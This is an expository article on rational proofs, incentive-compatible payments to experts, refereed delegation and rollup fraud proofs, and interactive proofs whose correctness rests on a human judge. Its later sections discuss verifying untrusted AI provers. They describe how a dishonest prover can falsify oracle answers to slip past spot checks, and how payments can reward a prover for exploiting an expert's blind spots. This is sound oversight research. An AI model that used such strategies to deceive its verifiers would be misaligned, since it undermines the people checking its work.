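- **Right answers have no cheap substitute.** A prover that does a tenth of the work should be right only about a tenth of the time. This fails for yes-or-no questions, where a coin toss is right half the time. It also fails if the prover has stored the answers or can reuse work from an earlier task.

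The second condition depends on where the tasks come from, and no payment rule can guarantee it. Campanelli and Gennaro gave a protocol that is sequentially composable for some circuits of limited depth.

### Provers with limited computing power

Despite these weaknesses, rational proofs have an advantage. Unlike classical proofs, they may not require the verifier to read the whole input. Campanelli and colleagues illustrate this with *parity*, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Changing any single bit changes the answer, and a verifier that reads only a few bits will usually miss the change, so it cannot reliably accept the right claim and reject the wrong one. In a rational proof, the verifier only has to pay slightly less on average for the wrong claim.

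The same argument also limits the gap. If the verifier reads 20 of a million bits, some bits have at most about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being read. Take two strings that differ only in such a bit. A prover holding one string can pretend to hold the other. Its answer is then wrong, but its payment changes only if the verifier reads that bit. For at least one of the two strings, this lie costs the prover at most about 1/50,000 of the top payment.

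A *rational argument* is a rational proof whose incentives need to hold only against provers with limited computing power. Siyao Guo, Pavel Hubáček, Alon Rosen and Margarita Vald introduced it in 2014. The definition allows a prover to gain a negligible amount by deviating, since the prover might break the cryptography by luck. But a prover that answers wrongly with *noticeable* probability must lose a noticeable amount. "Noticeable" means at least 1 divided by some fixed power of the input's length.

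In 2016, the same four researchers extended rational arguments to all polynomial-time computations by introducing *rational sum-checks*. These replace the last step of GKR, the only step that requires the verifier to read the whole input. In that step, the verifier needs a sum with one term for each part of the input. In a rational sum-check, the prover reports the sum, and the verifier calculates one randomly chosen term and sets the payment accordingly.

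Brier's rule needs an event that either happens or doesn't, so the verifier picks a term at random and uses it to set the odds of a coin toss. Suppose the terms are 3, 5, 2 and 7, and every term must be below 101. If the verifier picks 5, it tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 5/101. Averaged over the four terms, the chance of heads is 17/404, so the verifier can compute the sum, 17, from the prover's forecast. The prover has to report the sum without reducing it modulo the prime, because the remainder would not determine the chance of heads.

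The proven gap for *n* terms below *M* is 1/(*nM*)² of the top payment, or about one part in 163,000 here. With a prime near 2<sup>128</sup>, the gap would be far too small to matter. The researchers therefore also gave a version for finite fields whose elements are strings of digits added position by position. In this version, the verifier pays for the sum at one random position. With binary digits, the field can have 2<sup>128</sup> elements while the gap remains noticeable.

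A prover with a false output can now cheat either by relying on the random draws in the classical part to turn its claim into a true one, or by lying about the final sum, which loses it money on average. If the draws make the claim true with probability at most *s*, the combined protocol keeps at least a fraction 1 − *s* of the rational sum-check's payment gap.

The 2016 construction needs only two messages, but it relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to compute on data without decrypting it, and on a strong assumption about its security. The prover's time is polynomial in *T*, the number of steps in the computation. In 2024, Campanelli and colleagues reduced this to about *T* log *T*. They describe their construction as the first practical one for all polynomial-time computations. Its communication, number of messages and verifier's time grow only with the logarithm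 of the input's length, apart from factors that depend on the security level.

They start from the design of modern SNARKs but use cryptographic commitments only for the polynomials the prover creates during the proof. For the program and its public input, which the verifier can look up, they use rational proofs based on the circuit protocol. The verifier pays nothing if a cryptographic check fails, and otherwise pays the smallest reward from the rational proofs about the program. The verifier doesn't have to process a large database before querying it, or fingerprint it again after every change.

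A gap that is noticeable in the formal sense can still be a small amount of money. Adding up a million terms in pairs takes 20 layers, so the circuit protocol's bound on the gap is at most about a millionth of the top payment. Campanelli and colleagues leave open how far the Fiat-Shamir step can make such arguments non-interactive. A low chance of detection is a clear obstacle, because a prover whose lie is caught only once in a million attempts hardly needs the private retries that Fiat-Shamir allows.

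### Why short rational proofs cannot cover NP

A prover can use a single bit to tell the verifier whether a formula has a solution, if the verifier accepts a tiny difference in payment between right and wrong answers. For a formula with 20 variables, the verifier could pay 2<sup>−21</sup> dollars for "no". For "yes", it could pick a random setting of the variables and pay $1 if that setting satisfies the formula. If there is a solution, "yes" earns at least 2<sup>−20</sup> dollars on average, which is more than "no" earns. If there isn't one, "yes" earns nothing. A wrong answer may cost the prover only about half a millionth of a dollar, and each extra variable halves this.

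Campanelli and colleagues proved that a very short protocol can have a noticeable gap only if the verifier could solve the problem in polynomial time without a prover. Their theorem covers protocols in which the verifier's coins are public, the honest prover always succeeds, and the number of bits exchanged grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

When the prover and verifier exchange only logarithmically many bits, the tree of possible conversations has polynomially many branches. The verifier can estimate the average payment at the end of each branch by sampling its own coins, then work backward to find the prover's most profitable strategy. If the gap is noticeable, the estimates are accurate enough to show which answer that strategy gives, so the verifier can find the right answer without the prover. Unless NP problems are this easy, which hardly anyone expects, a short rational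 proof for all of NP must have a tiny gap.

Short rational arguments for NP are still possible because they rely on cryptography. Campanelli and colleagues built one that rewards a prover for knowing a solution. If a solution exists, a prover that doesn't know it earns noticeably less than one that does, so searching is worthwhile if the difference exceeds the cost of the search. They suggest that a foundation could use such a scheme to reward whoever finds a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The guarantee covers only true claims. If no solution exists, the prover's best strategy is to run the protocol anyway and collect whatever small reward it can.

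## What do these results offer someone who hires a better-informed expert?

A company that hires a market researcher is in much the same position as the verifier. The researcher knows more than the company, and the company doesn't want to redo the work. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, in which the principal (the company) corresponds to the verifier and the agent (the researcher) corresponds to the prover.

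The principal usually can't see how hard the agent works, a problem known as *moral hazard*. She also may not know what the agent knew before signing the contract, or whether the agent is an expert at all, which economists call *adverse selection*. Her main tool against both is the payment, but she can't pay more than she can afford or impose a penalty larger than the agent can afford.

In Azar and Micali's earlier work on rational proofs, the verifier lacked computing power. In *Computational principal-agent problems* (2018), they assume instead that arithmetic is free and data are expensive, with each piece of data costing the prover less than it costs the verifier. In one example, an information company has a database on the behaviour of many people. An outsider wants a single figure from it to price a new product, but would have to spend much more than the company to collect the same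 data.

### One interview is enough for a sum

Suppose a retailer wants to know how many of 100 households would buy a product. An interview costs the prover $1 and the retailer $10. Azar and Micali's contract for sums works like their protocol for counting the 1s among stored bits. The prover reports the total, then the retailer interviews one random household and pays by Brier's rule. The prover earns the highest average payment by reporting the true total.

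The method works for any sum whose terms have known bounds. The retailer looks up a term and uses it to set the odds of a coin toss, as in a rational sum-check. If some terms can be negative, it first adds a constant to every term.

This gives the prover a reason to report what it knows, but the prover also needs a reason to do the interviews. Suppose each household is equally likely to be a buyer or not, independently of the others, and the top payment is $2. A prover that interviews nobody and reports 50 earns exactly $1.50. A prover that interviews all 100 households earns $1.505 on average, so $100 of work raises its average pay by half a cent.

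Azar and Micali's remedy is to scale up the payments until the work is worthwhile for the expert. Here the factor has to be just over 20,000, which brings the average payment to about $30,100. The retailer could have done all the interviews itself for $1,000. The contract leaves the retailer only one of the 100 interviews to do, but it can be far more expensive than doing them all.

### Why a product takes two rounds

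For some questions, no payment for the answer alone will work unless the verifier checks every piece of data. Azar and Micali prove this for multiplication. The smallest case has two numbers, each either 1 or −1, of which the verifier looks up one:

| First number | Second number | Product | What the verifier may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | First is 1, or second is 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | First is −1, or second is −1 |
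| 1 | −1 | −1 | First is 1, or second is −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | First is −1, or second is 1 |

The top two rows contain the same four observations as the bottom two, so a given report, whether 1 or −1, earns the same total over the top two rows as over the bottom two. For an honest answer to pay best, "1" would have to earn more than "−1" in both top rows and less in both bottom rows, which is impossible because the totals are equal. The argument extends to any number of factors, because changing the sign of one unseen factor changes the sign of the product.

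The proof assumes that the prover reports only the product. If the prover also reported how many of the numbers are −1, the verifier could pay for that count as in the household survey and work out the product from it. Azar and Micali extend their result to approximate answers, provided the payment is a concave function of the reported number, meaning its graph never curves upwards.

With two rounds, one piece of data is enough again. The idea is to rewrite the product using sums:

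xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

If the numbers are 3 and 5, this is 16 − 1 = 15. The prover reports 15, and the verifier picks one of the two squares at random, say the first, and asks for the sum inside it. The prover reports 8. The verifier then looks up one of the two numbers. It uses that number to score the 8, uses the 8 to score the 15, and pays the prover for both reports.

Andrei Kolmogorov proved that every continuous function of *n* numbers between 0 and 1 is a sum of 2*n* + 1 terms, each of which depends only on a sum of *n* simpler terms. Azar and Micali use this theorem to build a two-round contract for any such function.

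The contract gives only an approximate answer, because the prover may misstate its second report to earn more for the first. The verifier limits this by making the second payment so large that only tiny lies are profitable. It can reach any accuracy it likes, but greater accuracy requires a larger second payment. With ten numbers, inner terms between −1 and 1, and a total squared error of at most 0.0001 in the inner sums, Azar and Micali's formula gives the second payment 126 million times the weight of the first.

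### An audit that never comes

The retailer has a much cheaper option, which Azar and Micali also describe. The retailer accepts the prover's total and usually pays nothing. One time in 100, it interviews all the households and pays $10,000 if the total was right. A prover that reports the right total then earns $100 on average, enough to cover its work, and the retailer spends an average of $10 on interviews, the same as under the contract for sums. But a prover that guesses 50 would be right about 8% of the time, so the payment has to rise to about $10,900 to make doing the work as profitable as guessing.

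This works only if the retailer could carry out the audit. Azar and Micali give the example of 100 experiments that each take the prover a day and the verifier a year. An audit would take a century, so the prover has no reason to expect any money. The owner of a private database has a different problem, because an audit would reveal the records it earns its income from.

### What the payments take for granted

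Azar and Micali assume that the prover is *risk-neutral*, meaning it cares only about its average profit. The retailer can then recover most of the $30,100 by charging an entry fee of $30,000, which economists call "selling the firm". If 55 households would buy, an honest prover gains $1,900 when the random household is a buyer and loses $2,100 when it isn't. Its average gain is $100, which just covers the cost of the interviews. A small research firm might well refuse, because it would have a 45% chance of losing $2,100 even if it did honest work. Paying with lottery tickets for a fixed prize wouldn't solve this, because the firm would still be weighing a chance of winning against a certain cost.

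The entry fee also requires a prover that has $30,000. Under what economists call *limited liability*, the prover can lose no more than the work it has put in, so the retailer can't charge the fee and has to pay the full $30,100.

A third party may also outbid the retailer. Overstating the total by five households costs the prover only $100 on average, so a supplier that wants the product launched could bribe the prover to do this for slightly more. To withstand a bribe of $1 million, the retailer would have to multiply its payments by another 10,000, to an average of $301 million. Schwartzbach (2021), in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, proves a related limit for a broad class of games: the largest penalty has to grow in proportion to the loss the scheme is meant to impose on cheats. He also assumes that everything has a price, so his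 results don't cover a prover that wants something money can't buy.

The retailer set its payments assuming that an interview costs the prover $1. If the true cost is $2, each interview earns the prover only about half of what it costs, so the prover does best to interview nobody and report 50. The retailer then pays about $30,000 for a guess, with no sign that anything is wrong. Overestimating the cost is safer but makes an already expensive contract more expensive. The calculation also depends on both sides agreeing about which answers are likely. If the prover already knows roughly how many households would buy, it has less to gain from the interviews.

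### Can a test expose a bluffer?

In the results so far, the prover can find the answer if it chooses to. A client who hires a forecaster may not know whether the forecaster has that ability. The obvious way to check is to compare a long series of forecasts with what happened and dismiss anyone who fails a statistical test.

Suppose that a test covers a fixed number of days and almost always passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that a bluffer who knows nothing about the weather can pass it too. We can treat the test as a game between the bluffer and the weather. If the bluffer knew the probabilities that governed the weather, it could state them and almost always pass. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that the bluffer can choose forecasts at random in a way that passes nearly as often, whatever the weather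 does.

This result doesn't apply to interactive proofs, because a claim about a formula is either true or false and the verifier can evaluate the formula at any point. Nobody can check a forecast of a 70% chance of rain this way, because the day can't be repeated.

Sandroni's bluffer may need an enormous amount of computation. In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra constructed a fast test that a forecaster without knowledge of the future can reliably pass only by solving problems thought to be very hard. The test protects a client from bluffers with ordinary computing power, but less so from a prover chosen for its superior computing power.

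Payment has a similar difficulty, because someone who knows nothing about the weather can forecast a 50% chance of rain and still collect $1.50 under Brier's rule. An entry fee of $1.51 would deter such people, but it would also deter an expert who knows that the chance is 50%. An expert who knows that it is 70% would expect $1.58 and still apply. In 2011, Moshe Babaioff and three co-authors argued that a client can accept losing some experts this way, because an expert who confirms what she already believed is worth little to her. She can screen out the ignorant if she only wants to attract experts whose knowledge is valuable for her decision.

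### Two servers and one disputed step

A client who can't assess one expert may hire a second. For computations, *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) shows how to settle any disagreement between the two with very little work.

Suppose the task is to double the number 1 eight times. One server answers 256 and the other 264. The verifier asks both for their value after four steps, and both report 16, so the error comes later. After six steps they report 64 and 66, and after five, 32 and 33, so they first disagree at the fifth step. The verifier doubles 16 itself, gets 32, and knows that the second server is wrong.

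Each question halves the part of the computation that could contain the disputed step. Finding that step takes three questions if the computation has eight steps, and about 30 if it has a billion, because 2<sup>30</sup> is just over a billion. In a real program, the value after each step is the entire contents of memory, so the servers send a hash of it instead. With 32 bytes per hash, 30 questions to two servers produce less than two kilobytes of answers. At the end, the verifier needs only the small part of memory that the disputed step uses, and a few more hashes to confirm that this part is genuine.

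The verifier gets the right answer if at least one server is honest and neither can find two different pieces of data with the same hash. For computations that fit a shallow, regular circuit, Canetti and his co-authors also give a one-round protocol that doesn't rely on cryptography. But if both servers give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the verifier accepts it.

This method is attractive mainly because an honest server does little more than run the program. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted it to machine learning. Most of them work at Gensyn, which is building a market for this kind of computing. They estimate that refereed delegation takes less than ten times as much work as the original computation, including the second server's work, while a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much. Faster cryptographic provers have since appeared.

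Verde first finds the training step at which two servers' results diverge, then the first operation within that step where they differ. Each server saves a limited number of checkpoints and sends all their hashes at once, because with fewer than 100 this is quicker than binary search. The servers then rerun only the disputed stretch, saving more closely spaced checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints at each level, each server repeats less than 6% of the training run to resolve a dispute. The verifier recomputes a single operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

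Two honest servers can disagree if they have different hardware. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and adds 1 afterwards, it gets 1. Different graphics processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, and a referee could mistake the difference for cheating.

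Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order. On one type of processor, it made a billion-parameter language model about 60% slower. Training a smaller model took up to four times as long. The library worked only when each server used a single processor, but large models run on many. Arun and colleagues also left open how to pay the servers and how to find ones unlikely to collude or share a fault.

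### Who checks when nobody cheats?

The largest use of refereed delegation is in *optimistic rollups*. A rollup processes transactions outside a blockchain such as Ethereum and posts only a summary of the resulting accounts to it. The blockchain, acting as the weak verifier, accepts the summary unless somebody disputes it within a set period, usually a week. Base's *Fault proof* describes how the two sides then narrow the dispute to a single instruction, which the blockchain runs.

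Optimism, another rollup, has let anyone with an Ethereum account bring a challenge since 10 June 2024, according to Hacken's *Fault Proofs*. Arbitrum introduced a new dispute system called BoLD on 12 February 2025. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimated that an attacker who got a false claim past it could take about $10 billion.

A challenge is possible only if somebody has run the computation and noticed the error, and the incentives to check are weak. A checker that finds no errors usually earns nothing. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Node, Two Roles* that anyone posting a rival claim on Arbitrum must also be able to lock up at least 3,600 ether. They work at Offchain Labs, the company that developed Arbitrum.

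Loi Luu and three co-authors named this problem the *verifier's dilemma* in 2015. *opML* (2024), which applies optimistic checking to machine learning, sets out the arithmetic. Suppose a check costs *C*, catching a cheat earns the checker a reward *R*, and a cheat that goes unnoticed costs the checker *L*. If the other side cheats with probability *p*, checking is worthwhile only if

*p*(*R* + *L*) > *C*.

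If a check costs $1 and *R* + *L* is $10,000, nobody has a reason to check if experts cheat less than once in 10,000 times. But if nobody checks, experts can cheat safely, so cheating won't stay that rare.

*OptiGame* identifies this as an *inspection game*, a standard model of the contest between an inspector and someone who may break the rules. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so both act at random. If someone would gain *B* by cheating unnoticed and lose a stake *S* if caught, cheating breaks even when the chance of a check is *B*/(*B* + *S*). With $10 million to gain, a $1 million stake requires checks about 91% of the time, while a $90 million stake requires them only 10% of the time. A larger stake makes cheating less attractive, but it pays for checks only if part of it goes to the person who catches the cheat.

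*Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) points out that businesses with a lot of money on a rollup have their own reasons to check. Their potential loss *L* can be large enough to justify the cost of checking even when cheating is very unlikely. Each would still prefer to leave the checking to somebody else.

*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) shows that giving a cheat's stake to whoever catches the cheat can fail when only one challenger gets paid. A cheat that sees an honest challenge coming can get an accomplice to challenge first and collect the reward. If the reward is the whole stake, the cheat loses almost nothing. If challengers have to bid for first place, competition can drive their profit too low to cover the cost of finding the error.

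Even when the order is random and fair, the reward has to cover what every challenger spends looking for the error. If 100 challengers each spend $1,000 to find it, and the winner spends a further $5,000 to pursue the dispute, the reward must be at least $105,000. Lee and colleagues recommend paying every valid challenger and destroying part of the stake, so that the cheat can't recover all of it. The stake then has to cover every challenger's full costs.

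An honest challenger can also run out of resources. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) notes that many dishonest provers acting together can start more disputes than one challenger can handle. The challenger's software can also have flaws. On 15 April 2026, Optimism's *op-challenger*, the program that watches for false claims and challenges them, received important security fixes, mandatory for all users. L2BEAT, a website that assesses rollups, describes a live rollup in which running the disputed computation can't settle any dispute correctly. The rollup's users have to trust a closed group of approved parties.

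*Accountable Safety for Rollups* describes two attempts to make checking worthwhile even when nobody cheats. Truebit, a service for outsourced computation, occasionally makes its provers post wrong answers on purpose, so that checkers have something to find. Arbitrum's design includes *attention challenges*, which penalise checkers that don't keep up with the computation.

The rollup could also pay people simply for running the computation, but it can't easily tell how many people are doing so. One operator can run the computation once and claim payment under 50 names. Anchuri and colleagues calculate how many independent operators such payments can support. Let *c* be the cost of running the computation and *d* the cost of each name an operator registers. If the total reward doesn't fall as more names register, the number of operators that each use only one name can't exceed

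1 + 2*d*/*c*.

When an extra name is cheap, existing operators can register one for less than a newcomer would pay to start up. For Arbitrum, Anchuri and colleagues measured *d* at $0.91 an hour, which limits the number to two. For each name, an operator has to prove that it knows a record of values from the computation. Making that record 16 times as long would raise the limit to 29, at a higher cost to honest operators. Shrinking the total reward once too many names have registered could support 30 at the original cost. Their model assumes that operators act alone, so it doesn't cover a group that shares one computation and splits the money.

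## Do the guarantees survive when correctness depends on human judgment?

In all the protocols so far, a formula, a program or a set of stored data determines whether the prover's claim is true. Much of the work people want to delegate to AI systems has no such criterion. Chen and colleagues give the example of training a language model to write long legal contracts. Whether a clause is acceptable depends on what an expert would say about it, and having an expert read every contract the model writes during training would cost far too much.

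Complexity theorists can model a task that depends on human judgment as an ordinary program that sometimes queries an oracle, in this case the human expert, and uses the answers. For a contract with 1,000 clauses, the program might query the expert on whether each clause is acceptable and then combine the 1,000 answers into a verdict. The prover runs the whole program, and the goal is for the verifier to check the verdict while asking the expert only a few questions.

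### Why sum-check fails with a human judge

In the last step of the sum-check example, the verifier evaluated the polynomial for "(x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>) or x<sub>3</sub>" at the point (7, 20, 50), which it could do because it knew the formula. Suppose an expert's opinion J(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) replaces "x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>", where x<sub>1</sub> is 1 if a contract caps the seller's liability, x<sub>2</sub> is 1 if it sends disputes to arbitration, and J is 1 if the expert would accept the contract. The expert can judge all four combinations of these clauses, but the verifier needs J(7, 20), which doesn't correspond to any contract.

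The verifier could calculate a value from the expert's four answers. The simplest polynomial that matches all of them has the following value at (7, 20):

114 J(0, 0) − 120 J(0, 1) − 133 J(1, 0) + 140 J(1, 1).

Every answer affects the result, so the verifier has to collect all four. If contracts had 30 such features, the verifier would need more than a billion opinions to calculate one value. The prover could state the value instead, but the verifier couldn't check it. Asking the expert to make up an answer for (7, 20) wouldn't help either, because the made-up answers would have to fit one low-degree polynomial.

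A theorem *relativises* if it remains true when all parties have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle answers. Shamir's theorem that interactive proofs cover PSPACE does not relativise. Guan and colleagues trace this to a 1994 paper by Richard Chang and six co-authors, who studied a random oracle, whose answers come from coin tosses made in advance. If programs and verifiers can all consult such an oracle, then with probability 1 PSPACE contains problems that no single prover can prove to a polynomial-time verifier.

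The random oracle stands in for a judge about whom the protocol assumes nothing. A human expert is not a random oracle, so the theorem doesn't rule out interactive proofs with human judges, but it does mean that such a proof has to use something known about the judge or the task.

### A rule of thumb for AI safety

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute drew on this problem to propose the heuristic that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to matter for AI safety. People can put questions to a human judge, but they can't write the judge down as a circuit or extend the judge's opinions to the points of a finite field.

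Irving and Marshall acknowledged that they had not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. They also said it could be good if somebody found an application that broke the rule, because non-relativising methods are often stronger. The rule applies only when the judge is a human or something equally hard to formalise. If a mathematical test can settle whether an answer is right, as with a proof in Lean, the verifier can use other methods.

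Relativising also isn't enough to make a result useful. An oracle that everyone can query represents the limits of human intuition but not those of a machine's intuition, such as an AI system's hunch that it can't justify.

Irving's preferred remedy is debate, which adds a second prover with opposing interests and reaches PSPACE with any oracle. Chen and colleagues accept the heuristic but look for a remedy that needs only one untrusted prover.

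### When one answer decides everything

No such remedy can work for every task. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that some computations with an oracle have no efficient proof of this kind. The intuition, according to Chen and colleagues, is that the output may depend on every answer the oracle gives, so the verifier would have to check them all.

For example, suppose a program computes parity by reporting whether an expert finds an odd or even number of 1,000 clauses acceptable, and the verifier can ask the expert only 50 questions. A dishonest prover picks one clause at random, pretends that the expert gave the opposite answer, and otherwise runs the honest prover's program. If the expert's answers are random, the verifier asks about that clause only 5% of the time on average. Otherwise, it sees exactly what it would see if the false answer were true, so it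 accepts.

The prover needs no extra computing power to cheat in this way, so cryptographic assumptions can't prevent it. The impossibility therefore covers arguments as well as interactive proofs.

### A payment needs only an ordinary question

The simplest rational proof, Azar and Micali's protocol for counting, avoids sum-check's problem because the verifier never needs a value at a point like (7, 20). The verifier tries one random true/false setting and pays the prover by Brier's rule. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe a contract, and a company wants to know how many of the 1,048,576 possible contracts its expert would accept. The prover reports a number. The company then draws one contract at random, shows it to the expert and pays the prover according to the expert's answer.

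The true count still earns the highest average payment wherever the expert's answers come from, so the protocol relativises. This is an inference from how the payment works. The incentive also holds if the expert is inconsistent, because the prover then does best by predicting how often the expert would accept a randomly drawn contract.

But a prover whose count is off by one still earns almost as much as one whose count is correct, and the verifier can't fix this by paying for a successful sum-check, because sum-check isn't available here.

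The payment also rewards the prover for predicting the expert's judgment, even when the expert is wrong. If the expert regularly overlooks a harmful clause, the prover earns the most by including the contracts with that clause in its count.

### Oracles that are polynomials

Sum-check works again if the oracle can give values at points like (7, 20). Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson introduced a weaker test than relativisation for this case. A result *algebrises* if it holds when the proof system can also query a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the oracle on ordinary inputs. Guan and colleagues note that Shamir's theorem algebrises.

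A human expert can't supply such a polynomial, but the owner of a database can calculate one from its entries. Chen and colleagues designed an argument for programs that consult an oracle of this kind, and their verifier needs just one query.

For a small example, suppose that the oracle answers *z* with *z*², modulo 101, and that the program asks about 3 and then 5.

1. The prover finds a polynomial for the questions, G(X) = 2X + 1, which equals 3 at X = 1 and 5 at X = 2. Its polynomial for the answers is F(X) = (2X + 1)². It sends a short commitment to each.
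2. The prover gives a succinct argument that the program produces the claimed output if its questions and answers are the values of G and F.
3. The verifier draws a random number, say 20. The prover reveals G(20) = 41 and F(20) = 65, and proves that these match its commitments.
4. The verifier asks the oracle about 41. The answer is 1,681, which is 65 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts.

If the prover had changed the second answer from 25 to 26, it would have had to commit to a different polynomial of degree at most 2. That polynomial could agree with the true one at no more than two of the 101 points, so checking one at random would almost certainly have exposed the lie. The verifier can test all the answers with one query, however many there are.

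The verifier needs someone trustworthy to answer that query. Calculating the polynomial's value at a random point generally requires every entry in the database, just as calculating J(7, 20) required all four opinions. The protocol also assumes that a problem about lattices is hard, so the AI-assisted attacks on lattice problems in late 2026 may be relevant to it.

### Tasks that tolerate a few wrong answers

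For human judges, Chen and colleagues restrict the task instead of the oracle. They call a computation *robust* if its output stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Parity is as far from robust as possible, while a vote with a clear winner is very robust.

Suppose a program checks whether an expert finds most of 1,000 clauses well drafted, and the expert would approve 700. To make the verdict "no", a dishonest prover has to falsify at least 200 answers. If it fixes all 1,000 answers in advance and the verifier then asks the expert 20 of the questions, the prover escapes detection with probability about 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or 1.2%. Twenty questions would also be enough for a million clauses if the proportions were the same.

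The spot checks work only if the prover can't change its answers afterwards. In one version, Chen and colleagues use a hash to prevent this:

1. The prover runs the program, records every question and answer, and sends a short hash of the record.
2. It gives a succinct argument that the record matches the hash, and that the program, when given the recorded answers, asks the recorded questions and produces the claimed output.
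3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, the prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the questions to the oracle.

The output stays correct if at most a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong, so a wrong output means that more than a fraction ε are wrong. The probability that all 2/ε spot checks miss these errors is at most 1/e², or about 14%. Repeating the protocol makes this probability as small as the verifier likes.

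### Fixing the answers without a hash

Chen and colleagues also give protocols that hold against provers with unlimited computing power. These don't use a hash, so the prover could try to adapt its record to the entries the verifier requests.

This doesn't help the prover if all the program's questions depend only on the input. The verifier can then use the GKR protocol to confirm that each revealed question is the right one, and can get the right answer from the oracle, so each entry has only one acceptable value.

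Many programs choose later questions based on earlier answers. For example, a program might first ask which country's law governs a contract and then ask about that country's rules. A few false early answers can change many later questions. The prover could then wait to see which later entries the verifier requests before choosing which early answers to falsify.

To prevent this, the prover has to send a *checksum* for each level of questions at the start. Suppose that the correct answers at one level are 1, 0, 1, 1 and that the spot checks might miss one false answer. The checksum can be two numbers, the sum of the answers (3) and the sum of each answer times its position (8). Changing the second answer gives 4 and 10, and changing the third gives 2 and 5. No two lists with at most one false answer have the same checksum, so the prover has to choose its list before it sees the verifier's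 questions. Allowing for 100 false answers takes 200 numbers.

The next table gives the resources that Chen and colleagues' four protocols use, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The input has length *n*, and the program is a circuit of depth *D* that makes ℓ oracle queries in *d* levels. In the first two rows, the chance of accepting a false output is 2<sup>−σ</sup>.

| Task | Can later questions depend on earlier answers? | Sound against | Verifier's questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Rounds |
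|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | No | Any prover | σ/ε | σ(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | *D* |
| Robust | Yes | Any prover | σ*d*/ε | σ*d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | *dD* |
| Robust | Yes | Provers that can't break the cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* | Constant |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Yes | Provers that can't break the cryptography | 1 | *n* | 1 (grows only logarithmically) |

The first two protocols save the expert's time but may not save computing time. If a program has a million questions and depth 100, and ε = 10%, then apart from the factor σ, the verifier asks the expert about 10 questions, but εℓ*D* is 10 million, ten times the number of questions in the program.

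The verifier can reduce its own computing by having the expert answer more questions. A task that tolerates 10% false answers also tolerates 0.01%, so the verifier can run the protocol with ε = 0.01%. Its computing then falls to roughly 20,000 steps, but the expert has to answer about 10,000 questions. Since an expert's time costs far more than a computer's, ε = 10% will usually be the better choice.

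### Questioning a model that cannot remember

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues proposed using *rewindable interactive proofs* to avoid both the hash and the checksums. These protocols use the fact that whoever runs an AI model can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask something else. The restored model has no record of the first question.

Suppose a prover claims to have written down three yes-or-no entries that are all different, which is impossible because at least two must match. If the verifier asks for two entries in one conversation, the prover can answer "yes" and then "no" every time and never get caught. If the verifier instead restores the prover to the same state before each question, the reply can depend only on which entry the verifier asked for, so the prover has one fixed reply for each entry. A verifier that compares a random pair then catches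 the prover at least one time in three. The saved state has to include any random numbers the prover will use, so that they can't differ between questions.

In the full protocol, the prover records every value in the computation and encodes the record so that any two records differ in many places. It does not send this long text to the verifier. To read a symbol, the verifier resets the prover to its state just after fixing the text. The verifier uses a few symbols to check that the text encodes a valid run of the program, given the recorded answers. With the prover's help, it then recovers about 1.8/ε of the recorded questions and answers and compares the answers with the oracle's.

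One run accepts a wrong output with probability at most one third, even if the prover has unlimited computing power, and repeating the protocol lowers that probability. The verifier first processes the circuit once, which takes about as long as running it. After that, apart from logarithmic factors, the verifier's time depends only on ε and the lengths of the input and output, not on the circuit's size or depth. The honest prover's time is roughly proportional to the size of the computation.

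Restoring a prover to an earlier state makes it forget what the verifier has asked since then, so asking it a new question is much like questioning a second suspect in a separate room. Guan and colleagues prove that rewindable proofs are exactly as powerful as proofs with several provers that can't communicate. Without an oracle, rewindable proofs cover all of NEXP, so rewinding lets a verifier with a single prover check problems beyond PSPACE, the limit for ordinary interactive proofs.

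### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small neural network that guesses a digit from only six pixels. It was right for 59.4% of random views of this size. The program gave the network many random views of one image and reported whether more than half of its guesses were a particular digit.

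The experiment used 50 images and increased the number of views from 256 to 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million. The verifier's median number of oracle queries stayed between 74 and 80. At the largest size, the program itself made 840,000 times as many. The verifier's number hardly changed because robustness stayed nearly constant. A dishonest prover typically had to falsify about 31% of the answers, so each spot check missed with probability at most 0.69. It takes 77 such checks to bring the chance of missing every false answer below 2<sup>−41</sup>.

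The savings in time were smaller:

| Views | Running the program directly | Verifier's time, as a multiple of this | Prover's time, as a multiple of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>8</sup> (256) | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 2<sup>16</sup> (65,536) | 14.9 microseconds | 46.2 | 117 |
| 2<sup>22</sup> (about 4 million) | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 | 60.9 |
| 2<sup>26</sup> (about 67 million) | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 | 58.8 |

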